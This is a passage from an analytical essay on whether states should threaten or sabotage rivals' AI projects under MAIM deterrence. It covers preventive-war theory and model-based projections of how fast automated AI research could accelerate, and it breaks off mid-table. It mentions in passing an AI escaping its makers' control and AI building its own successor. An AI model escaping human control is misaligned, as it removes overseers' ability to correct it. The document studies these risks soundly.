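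Abecassis had already objected that the fallback of using transparency measures to support earlier lines is circular. Under MAIM, the threat of attack is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs those inspections to detect. It could threaten a rival's ordinary data centres or other assets instead, but Abecassis thinks states would resist such blackmail.

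Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual path, in which states can begin with vague threats and limited sabotage, then accept inspections because both sides prefer them to an uncontrolled race. That could work if states have years to do it. It would not help governments that learned how fast an automated research loop runs only by watching a rival run one, because by then the rival would have passed every earlier threshold. To have the fallback ready, governments would need to build the inspection system based on forecasts, before anyone had automated research.

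Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison fits poorly with a trigger at automation. The 2015 agreement limited enrichment, long before Iran could have assembled a weapon, and the equivalent in AI would be a limit on chips or training.

### The cost of an early line

An early line would forbid much useful AI. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP is a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Companies would have to stop building better general-purpose models, and most work on more efficient AI chips would end. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up beneficial AI, cost industry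 and investors money, and surrender America's lead. They also admit that governments could abuse some of its powers, such as tracking researchers, though they expect the current race to pose a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

They think the sacrifice is worth making because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to lead to human extinction. A government that mainly fears domination by a rival has less reason to agree, since it would have to give up its own AI industry to remove a threat that might never appear. It would also have more trouble making an early threat credible. Much of the world would see bombing a data centre under construction, which might only ever run chatbots, as aggression, while bombing one where thousands of AIs are designing their successors could look like self-defence.

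Abecassis asks why states have not already gone beyond export restrictions and threatened or sabotaged AI projects to stop AI progress. Scher and colleagues partly answer this by saying that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A treaty would require both governments to become worried enough while the danger was still only predicted.

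## The case for waiting for clearer evidence

A government that doubts the danger can also wait and watch. Several analysts give reasons for waiting, although most are arguing against MAIM as a whole, not for a later trigger. Some expect a state to have more time than Abecassis thinks. Others fear that an attack on a harmless project could start a war.

### How much time a state would have

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks an automated research loop that takes months to years would probably give a rival time to notice and respond. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is about a scenario in which the United States races towards superintelligence and China decides whether to sabotage it. If AI improves too fast, China may not notice in time, but with slow enough progress the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate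 other countries. A loop of months to years falls between these extremes.

How wide is this middle ground? In the simple model where both countries' loops run at the same constant speed, the leader's advantage has to become decisive before the follower automates too. If the leader automates $L$ months ahead, a decisive advantage means software $K$ times as efficient as the follower's, and the follower needs $R$ months to respond, a loop with doubling time $D$ is both dangerous and stoppable only if

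$$R < D \log_2 K \le L.$$

Suppose the lag is six months, the response takes four, and a sixteenfold advantage is decisive. Then the middle ground covers doubling times between one month and six weeks. A follower that needs seven months to respond has no middle ground, because any loop fast enough to be decisive would be too fast to stop. Delaney's trade-off is therefore little help to a state whose response time is longer than its lag. The middle ground would be wider if the leader's advantage kept growing for other reasons, such as a larger stock of chips.

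The trailing state might also catch up by stealing models. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A state that expects to copy its rival's best work has less reason to attack and can decide later. But Delaney also points out that China has fewer chips and might not keep up even with the same models.

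In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that there will be any sudden leap to respond to. He expects superintelligence to arrive in a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. But small steps can still come quickly. If an automated laboratory took all thousand in four months, a state that needed nine months to respond would be just as late as if there had been one big leap.

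Mazarr's point about physical delays is stronger. Scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make products, which can take years even if the AI behind them improves in weeks. If a rival needs a year to turn better software into weapons, other states have that year on top of whatever warning they get from the research loop. Cyberweapons are an exception, because they need no factory.

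Waiting also looks safer if a late response would not be fatal. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that advanced AI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear state, because that state could answer a serious enough threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. He concludes that governments have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first. If that is right, a state that waits too long may end up poorer and weaker, but nobody will conquer it. Nuclear weapons would not help, however, against an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

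### What Delaney's estimate covers

Delaney breaks MAIM down into three premises and gives each a rough probability, assuming that the ones before it hold.

| Premise | Delaney's credence | Chance that it and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
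| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

The result is about a 25% chance that this sequence slows AI development by at least six months. Delaney expects China to understand AI better as its effects become visible, but thinks the Chinese establishment may find predictions of total domination hard to accept. The case for sabotage seems strong to Delaney, but starting sabotage would be psychologically and institutionally difficult. On the last premise, Delaney thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that Americans would much rather negotiate than fight a major war.

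The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China carries out a damaging attack and the United States does not back down, which is a large risk for a policy meant to promote stability.

But the estimate does not tell a government where to put its trigger. China could delay American AI by six months by attacking either a half-built data centre or a running research loop, and Delaney's second premise would count both. The speed of the loop matters mainly to the first premise, as one reason why China might see the danger coming. The estimate may also be too low as a measure of deterrence. If China's threat were so convincing that the United States never raced, there would be no attack, and the second premise would fail even though MAIM had worked. Delaney treats whether such a standoff would last and whether anyone should want it as separate questions.

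Delaney calls the start of automated research "quite fuzzy and continuous". The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, and never give China an obvious moment to act. But Delaney also suggests that an imprecise trigger can still deter. NATO has not specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before a member state shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire.

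### The danger of striking too early

A vague trigger may deter a rival, but it can also lead the state that set it to attack by mistake. This was a central worry of Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as "Superintelligence Strategy". In Mazarr's later summary, they doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

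Rehman and colleagues also argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a rival that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. They add that the threat might not deter anyway, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The possibility that a rival finishes first is a reason to strike early, but Rehman and colleagues can still use it against MAIM because they object to preventive threats at any stage.

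RAND's exercises suggest how a belief in fast progress could lead to rash decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed the first country to develop it would have an advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. But those procedures give officials a chance to question weak intelligence before anyone acts on it.

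Leaders who wait may still misjudge what they have learned. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and their advisers often treat information about an opponent's military as more precise than it is, and that this false certainty can make war more likely. The error is most common when a country's senior diplomats have no part in the estimates, or when its leader has never been in combat. Intelligence on a foreign AI laboratory would probably be highly secret, which makes it easy to leave the diplomats out. A policy of waiting for clearer evidence therefore needs a way to stop officials from growing more confident without better evidence.

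### Why a fast shift in power makes attack tempting

Political scientists call an attack preventive when a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. War is costly, so both sides could gain by making a deal instead. In "Rationalist explanations for war" (1995), Fearon argued that a deal can fail because the rising state cannot commit to treating the other well once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that if power shifts far and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promises. The other state foresees this and attacks before it becomes weaker.

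An invented example shows why the speed of a power shift matters. Two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year to whoever holds it. Both value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so holding it forever is worth 10 units today. The winner of a war would keep it for good, but each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. If the declining state has a 50% chance of winning now, a war is worth 4 units to it (half of 10, minus 1). Suppose its chance will fall to 10% within a year. A war will then be worth nothing to it, and the rising state will no longer have to offer it anything. The most the rising state can give up today is this year's 1 unit, which is less than the 4 units the declining state expects from war, so the declining state does better by attacking.

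If the same fall takes ten years, waiting a year lowers the value of war only from 4 units to 3.6, which is worth 3.24 today. The rising state can make up the difference by handing over 0.76 units this year and less in each later year, so a peaceful deal is possible. In general, if a war is worth $w_0$ now and $w_1$ next year, and $\delta$ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, no deal can prevent an attack when

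$$w_0 > 1 + \delta w_1.$$

A faster research loop makes $w_1$ fall further before the two sides can reach another bargain. This shortens the time for checking the evidence and makes acting without it more tempting. Larger losses from fighting reduce that temptation. If a state lost 5 units by fighting instead of 1, attacking would be worth nothing even today, however fast the shift. This is why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war, and why deniable sabotage, which brings smaller losses, is more tempting than missiles.

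The United States might instead try to reassure China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible when a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AI for domination. Delaney suggests that the United States could make an unusual kind of promise by adding two requirements to the rules that govern its AI's behaviour. The AI would have to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and it would have to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. China would have to trust that these rules were really in the model and would survive later training. Delaney also doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself this much.

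Unlike ordinary economic growth, a research loop begins because a government or company chooses to start it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models such choices, with a state that can shift the balance of power by investing in its military. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the state knows they would attack and so does not invest. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Some of those attacks will hit a state that has not invested, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

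This result is both encouraging and worrying for MAIM. Like MAIM, the model's peaceful outcome depends on a threat of preventive attack, so RAND cannot simply treat such threats as destabilising. But that outcome also requires others to see the investment clearly, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. If so, states may attack on suspicion.

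RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply preventive-war theory to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors that matter in their analysis: the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs closely match the case that Hendrycks and his co-authors make for MAIM, so a government that accepted their whole argument would be among the most likely to strike too soon.

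Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This counts against waiting, because if a follower holds back until the evidence is clear, the leader may finish first and be prepared to attack the follower's project.

In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps disagrees that speed is the main danger. Kreps thinks that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long, murky period before general AI arrives, and that faster progress could be safer because it would shorten that period. This argument depends on governments being able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of a rival's progress. A secret research loop would speed up progress while hiding those signs.

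### Whether graduated responses solve the problem

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that a state that could not see what its rival was doing might panic and strike even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Debs and Monteiro's model, in which mistaken attacks can happen without a deterrence doctrine, supports them. But a doctrine can make such attacks more likely, because a state that adopts MAIM will prepare its cyber units to attack at short notice and may feel that it has to carry out its threats to keep them credible.

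Hendrycks and Khoja propose the escalation ladder as a remedy. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to tell its rival that it has gone too far. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a theoretical article on shifts in power, gives some support to limited pressure. In its model, if a declining state contains its rival by measures short of war, the rival has less to gain by faking friendliness. The rival's cooperation then becomes a believable sign of good intentions, and the declining state need not go to war even when the shift in power is large. However, the model deals with uncertainty about what the rival wants, whereas in a false alarm the state is wrong about what the rival is doing.

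Limited sabotage makes each mistake less costly, but it also makes mistakes more common. Suppose a response costs $C$, a rival's decisive advantage would cost $B$, and the response has a chance $s$ of preventing it. Acting is then worthwhile if the state thinks the project is dangerous with a probability above

$$q^* = \frac{C}{sB}.$$

Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival gained a decisive advantage. A missile strike with a loss of 40 units and an 80% chance of working makes sense only if the state is more than 50% sure that the project is dangerous. Covert sabotage with a loss of 4 units and a 40% chance of working makes sense at anything over 10%. If the state's estimates are accurate and it sabotages ten projects that are each just over 10% likely to be dangerous, about nine will be harmless. The losses from those nine mistakes total 36 units, less than the loss from one mistaken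 missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore answers part of the RAND objection, because a state can respond to weak evidence without starting a war as long as the losses from sabotage stay small.

The harm from sabotage may not stay low. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American threat of a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack could also cover sabotage of an AI project. An act the attacker regards as a mild warning may look to the victim like the start of a war, especially if the victim knows its project was harmless. If such misunderstandings raised the average harm from sabotage from 4 to 20, the state would again have to be 50% sure before acting, and sabotage would lose its advantage over a missile strike.

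The victim's reaction could also produce a second false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a rival fortifies its AI projects and ignores both demands for transparency and early sabotage, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a country with nothing to hide might do much the same after an unprovoked attack. Some RAND researchers recommend fortification to keep the peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient. Mazarr recommends spreading out, concealing and defending AI facilities so that nobody could expect to cripple them in one strike, and proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. If the United States followed this advice while China followed MAIM, China could mistake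 a defensive measure for a bid for dominance.

Mazarr's promises could help if AI shifts power gradually, as Mazarr expects. If the shift is rapid, Powell's argument applies to them too, because neither side could trust the other to keep its word after pulling far ahead.

Gradual escalation also takes time. Suppose a state needs two months to prepare each step, carry it out and see how the rival reacts. Four steps would take eight months. If software efficiency doubled every month once the rival had automated its AI research, and a hundredfold gain were decisive, the state would have less than seven. Unless the first steps slowed the rival's research, the state would have to start escalating before the rival had automated, when the evidence was weakest, or skip to the more violent steps.

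## How fast an automated research loop is projected to run

An eight-month escalation is far too slow if software efficiency doubles every month, but comfortably fast enough if it doubles every six months. Most published projections of the loop's speed use the same economic model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed steady through the twentieth century while the number of researchers kept rising.

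In the model, discoveries get harder to make, but better software supplies more AI researchers to make them. The loop speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and slows down if it doesn't.

### How each doubling affects the next

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the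 two AIs finish it in six weeks, and each later doubling is shorter still. Mathematically, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Economists take such a result to mean that the model no longer describes reality at that point.

The outcome depends on a number called $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. For software to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so the doubling takes

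$$q = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes $D_0$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_n = D_0 \times \frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

months, or simply $nD_0$ when $r$ is exactly 1. The table applies this to an invented laboratory whose first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make its software about a thousand times as efficient.

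| $r$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27 days | 11 days | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 36 days | 4.8 months | 25 months |

The totals differ by a factor of four, but the second doublings differ by only nine days. Measurements of software progress are rough, so even the laboratory might not know for some time which row of the table it was in. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness to the standard model to study this problem, including how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. To estimate how much warning it will have, a government must therefore rely mainly on estimates of $r$ made before the loop begins.

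The simple formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Other versions add a second number, $p$, for how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra researchers, and multiply the exponent by it:

$$q = 2^{p(1/r - 1)}.$$

If researchers often duplicate one another's work or have to wait for chips, $p$ is well below 1. At $p = 0.3$, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23%. The invented laboratory's ten doublings then take 8.6 months at $r = 1.2$ and 12.8 months at $r = 0.8$. A low $p$ weakens the feedback, so progress speeds up less when $r$ is above 1 and slows down less when $r$ is below 1.

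### Evidence on diminishing returns

Before anyone automates research, researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. The research organisation Epoch AI has done this for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson collect its central estimates.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
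| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, the field closest to today's leading AI. Epoch's range for that field is 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust the figure upward for improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and again for new abilities, which efficiency measurements miss. Each adjustment might double the figure. Their resulting best guess is 1 to 4.

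But those estimates come from a period when researchers got more chips every year, which allowed more experiments and made new discoveries easy to find at each new scale of computing. Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 71% as long at the top, so the historical record doesn't settle whether the loop would speed up.

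A loop that slows down could still worry a rival. If $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI already improves at roughly this pace from software and chips together. The laboratory would be making that much progress starting from AI that could already do all the research there.

More recent estimates are slightly higher. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the plausible range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Chan and colleagues also list reasons the method could mislead. Computing power grew alongside the workforce, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Ho and Whitfill measure research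 effort by the number of people who have published in a field, which is a crude measure. Existing estimates also track the cost of training a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one.

Estimates of $r$ could also be too low. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, counting copies understates the value of a model that makes better discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the usual models measure research in a single unit of efficiency, which obscures the difference between cheaper AI and more capable AI. It models research as a set of tasks that AI gradually learns to do.

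### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The most detailed projection is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. It holds the company's chips constant and projects its software progress. Because nobody knows the right inputs, they use the Monte Carlo method, running the simulation many times with values drawn at random from ranges they consider plausible.

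| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress from automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Response to extra researchers, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The first input, the initial speed-up, matters because the research workforce grows suddenly on the day the company automates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months. With their median speed-up of eight, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. They count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many AIs. Their sources for the speed-up include small surveys of AI researchers, which imply factors of 10 to 28, and a simple economic formula, which gives 15. They chose a lower median because weaker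 AI systems would already have found many of the easy gains.

They start from Epoch's estimate of $r$ for image recognition, 1.4. They double it to account for new abilities, then raise it to about 4 for improvements after the main training. They lower it to 3 because the company has no extra chips for experiments, then to 1.7 because its computing no longer grows in scale, and finally to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. In the simulation, $r$ keeps falling as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible.

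They estimate that limit by comparing AI with people. They suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes $10^{28}$ FLOP to train, compared with about $10^{24}$ FLOP for a person's lifetime of learning. This suggests that AI could become 10,000 times more efficient at learning before it matched a person. They then raise the limit further, because evolution probably didn't find the best possible way to learn.

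| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least ten years | About 20% | About 10% |

"Progress" here includes gains from both software and chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so a company with fixed chips must make six years of software progress to match three years of overall progress. If $r$ were exactly 1, an immediate sixfold speed-up would be enough to do this in a year, and their ranges imply about a 60% chance of a speed-up at least that large. Ten years of progress in one year is much harder, because the loop must keep accelerating and the limits must be far away.

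These percentages depend heavily on judgement. The five adjustments to $r$ nearly cancel out, so the median is close to the figure for image recognition. Without the doubling for new abilities, the median would be 0.6, and the typical loop would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their inputs involve guesswork, above all the distance to the limits. Their assumption that $r$ declines steadily until software reaches those limits is also questionable. Returns could collapse after a hundredfold improvement even if a trillionfold one were possible in principle, which would make the chance of ten years' progress in one year much lower than 20%.

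The simulation also leaves out pauses for people to understand what the AIs have built, check that it is safe or take legal advice. However, a real company would probably keep buying chips, which would add to the progress. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which automation arrives gradually over five years. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%, probably because they started this version with more favourable values of $r$ and more room for improvement. If automation is gradual, some of the acceleration will come before full automation, and a trigger set at that point would miss it.

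Other forecasters expect a faster intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of one quicker than the median case in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI might plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

### Lags in software, chip design and chip production

All these projections cover only software. AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them, and both would feed back into AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays in the three loops (software, chip design and chip production) and gives rough odds that each would accelerate by itself once AI had automated it.

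| Loop | Main delay | Length of delay | Chance of accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About three months | About 50% |
| Chip design | Adapting factories and making new chips | Many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years | About 80% |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate, because extra research has historically produced greater gains in hardware than in software, and robots that can build robots can double their own numbers. So an explosion could still happen if the software loop failed to accelerate, but it would begin slowly and need physical work that foreign governments could see. The software loop needs no new factories, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first.

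Forethought thinks a software intelligence explosion would most likely begin in the United States, where its owners could control it tightly. China and the Gulf states could play a larger part in an explosion that needed industrial capacity. An American lead in software might not last in that case, which would give China less reason to attack.

The delay within a loop also matters, and the philosopher Toby Ord examines it in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord defines a loop's generation time as the time it takes to design and train a new AI and put it to work on the next. Doubling time also depends on how much better each generation is. A loop that doubles efficiency every month and one that quadruples it every two months have the same doubling time, but the second has twice the generation time.

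The usual projections use equations that treat improvement as continuous, which is how they can reach infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that a loop made of separate generations can do this only if the generations keep getting shorter. If they took one month, then half a month, then a quarter and so on, the laboratory could in theory complete infinitely many in two months. If every generation took at least a week, it could complete only finitely many by any date, so its software could never become infinitely good in a finite time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely.

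Progress can be faster than exponential even if every generation takes the same time. Suppose training always takes three months, but each generation finds larger improvements than the last. If the first makes software twice as efficient, the second four times and the third 16 times, the total gain after nine months is 128-fold. Ord's argument rules out runaway growth in the mathematical sense, but a state can gain a decisive advantage over a rival without it.

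### Training time

A large training run now takes three months or more, and this would be the main obstacle to shortening generations. Eth and Davidson think companies could use some of their efficiency gains to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and still get a result that would have taken ten times as much computation with the old software. It could also improve an existing model with short bursts of further training or better tools, without retraining it from scratch.

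Davidson and Houlden tested the first of these ideas. In a variant of their simulation, training time has to halve whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, and the company gives up one doubling of software to achieve this. Their probabilities change by no more than two percentage points. The test assumes that greater efficiency can always shorten training. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how far companies could take such methods. If training took at least two months, a laboratory could train only two new models in succession in four months, and any further improvement would have to come from changes to models it already had.

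### Chips for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips would have a thousandth as much computing power for each researcher. Whether this would slow progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. If it is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. A standard formula for the total research input $R$ from labour $L$ and chips $C$, with equal weight on each, is

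$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a laboratory multiplies its researchers by 1,000 and adds no chips. Its research input grows 266-fold at $\sigma = 2$ and about 32-fold as $\sigma$ approaches 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it only doubles, and even infinitely many researchers could not increase it further.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. The two are substitutes in its first model but complements in its second, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI systems. The same data can therefore support a projection of either a fast loop or almost none.

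The two results differ because one assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the best models and the other does not. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from small models, better software lets it run more experiments on the same chips. But if it has to test ideas close to full size, efficiency gains don't help. An experiment of a given size takes less compute, but the laboratory also uses the gains to build more powerful models, which need bigger experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion would be impossible in this second case.

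There is some evidence that small experiments can help predict the results of larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also get more from each experiment by catching mistakes before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear. But companies seem to value having a lot of computing for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments.

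Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way that chips could limit the loop. Some software improvements work well only in very large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high levels of computation than at low ones. AI researchers might invent algorithms that need more computation than their laboratory's chips can supply, and the models' abilities would then stop improving until the laboratory bought more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so this limit would keep rising over several years. In a four-month loop, a laboratory whose chips grew at that rate would have only about 50% more by the end, so it would be fairly accurate to assume a fixed supply.

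Davidson and Houlden assume that $\sigma$ is exactly 1. This falls between Whitfill and Wu's two findings, and the data don't clearly favour it over either. If chips and researchers are strong complements, the company's extra labour will be worth much less than it is in the simulation.

### Tasks that AI does badly

Fully automated research, by definition, has no tasks left that only people can do, so tasks that are hard to automate would mainly delay the start of the loop. They could still slow it afterwards if AI did them adequately but improved at them more slowly than at everything else.

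Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs on two processes, each using half the computing power. If researchers make the first process far more efficient but make no progress on the second, the whole system can become at most twice as efficient, even if the first process ends up needing no computing power. Progress would be rapid at first and then stall. Some processes are also already near their limits. For example, software that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

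A shortage of data could cause a similar stall. AI agents can test new algorithms quickly, which gives them plenty of data to learn from. Such data is scarcer in biology and other fields that depend on slow experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, at least in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything at once.

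The speed of the loop is an imperfect guide to the danger a rival state faces. A thousandfold gain in research efficiency might bring a huge advantage in finding software flaws but little in designing submarines. But programming skill carries over directly to cyberattacks, so even narrow progress could produce one of the weapons rivals fear most.

### Forecasts and sceptics

The automated research loop does not yet seem strong enough to accelerate by itself. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated its strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself, without more people or chips, if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since early 2025. The 9% estimate relies on Anthropic staff saying AI had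 made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably an exaggeration. They also think the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

This calculation describes laboratories that still depend on people, so it is a weak guide to the pace after full automation. But it is evidence against the idea that AI research is already in a runaway feedback loop. The answer also depends heavily on a few numbers that are poorly known because companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

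Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical about the loop itself. In 2025 they doubted that a software explosion would raise efficiency more than tenfold, which is just over three doublings. That is less than the sixteenfold gain that gave the imaginary laboratory described earlier a decisive advantage. If they are right, a laboratory that automated its research would get a useful head start, but would need more chips to improve much further.

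Cunningham and colleagues also report forecasts of how soon AI might take over or speed up its own development. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, the evaluation group METR asked experts and practised forecasters how likely effective computation, the combined effect of chips and software, was to grow three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. They answered before most of the advances of 2026, so their figures may now be too low.

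### From full automation to a large lead

Unlike Davidson and Houlden, Chan and colleagues assume no immediate jump in speed when a laboratory automates. In their projection, the first software doubling after automation takes four and a half months, as it does today, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, software is improving ten times as fast as it does now, so a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

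The table shows how long gains of different sizes would take under four sets of assumptions. The first three rows use inputs from Davidson and Houlden's ranges with $p = 0.3$, and hold $r$ constant for simplicity. Letting $r$ fall, as it does in their simulation, would slow the longer runs somewhat.

| Assumptions | First doubling | Sixteenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
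| Immediate speed-up of 32, $r = 1.2$ | 3 days | 11 days | 17 days | 25 days |
| Immediate speed-up of 8, $r = 1.2$ | 11 days | 6 weeks | 2.3 months | 3.2 months |
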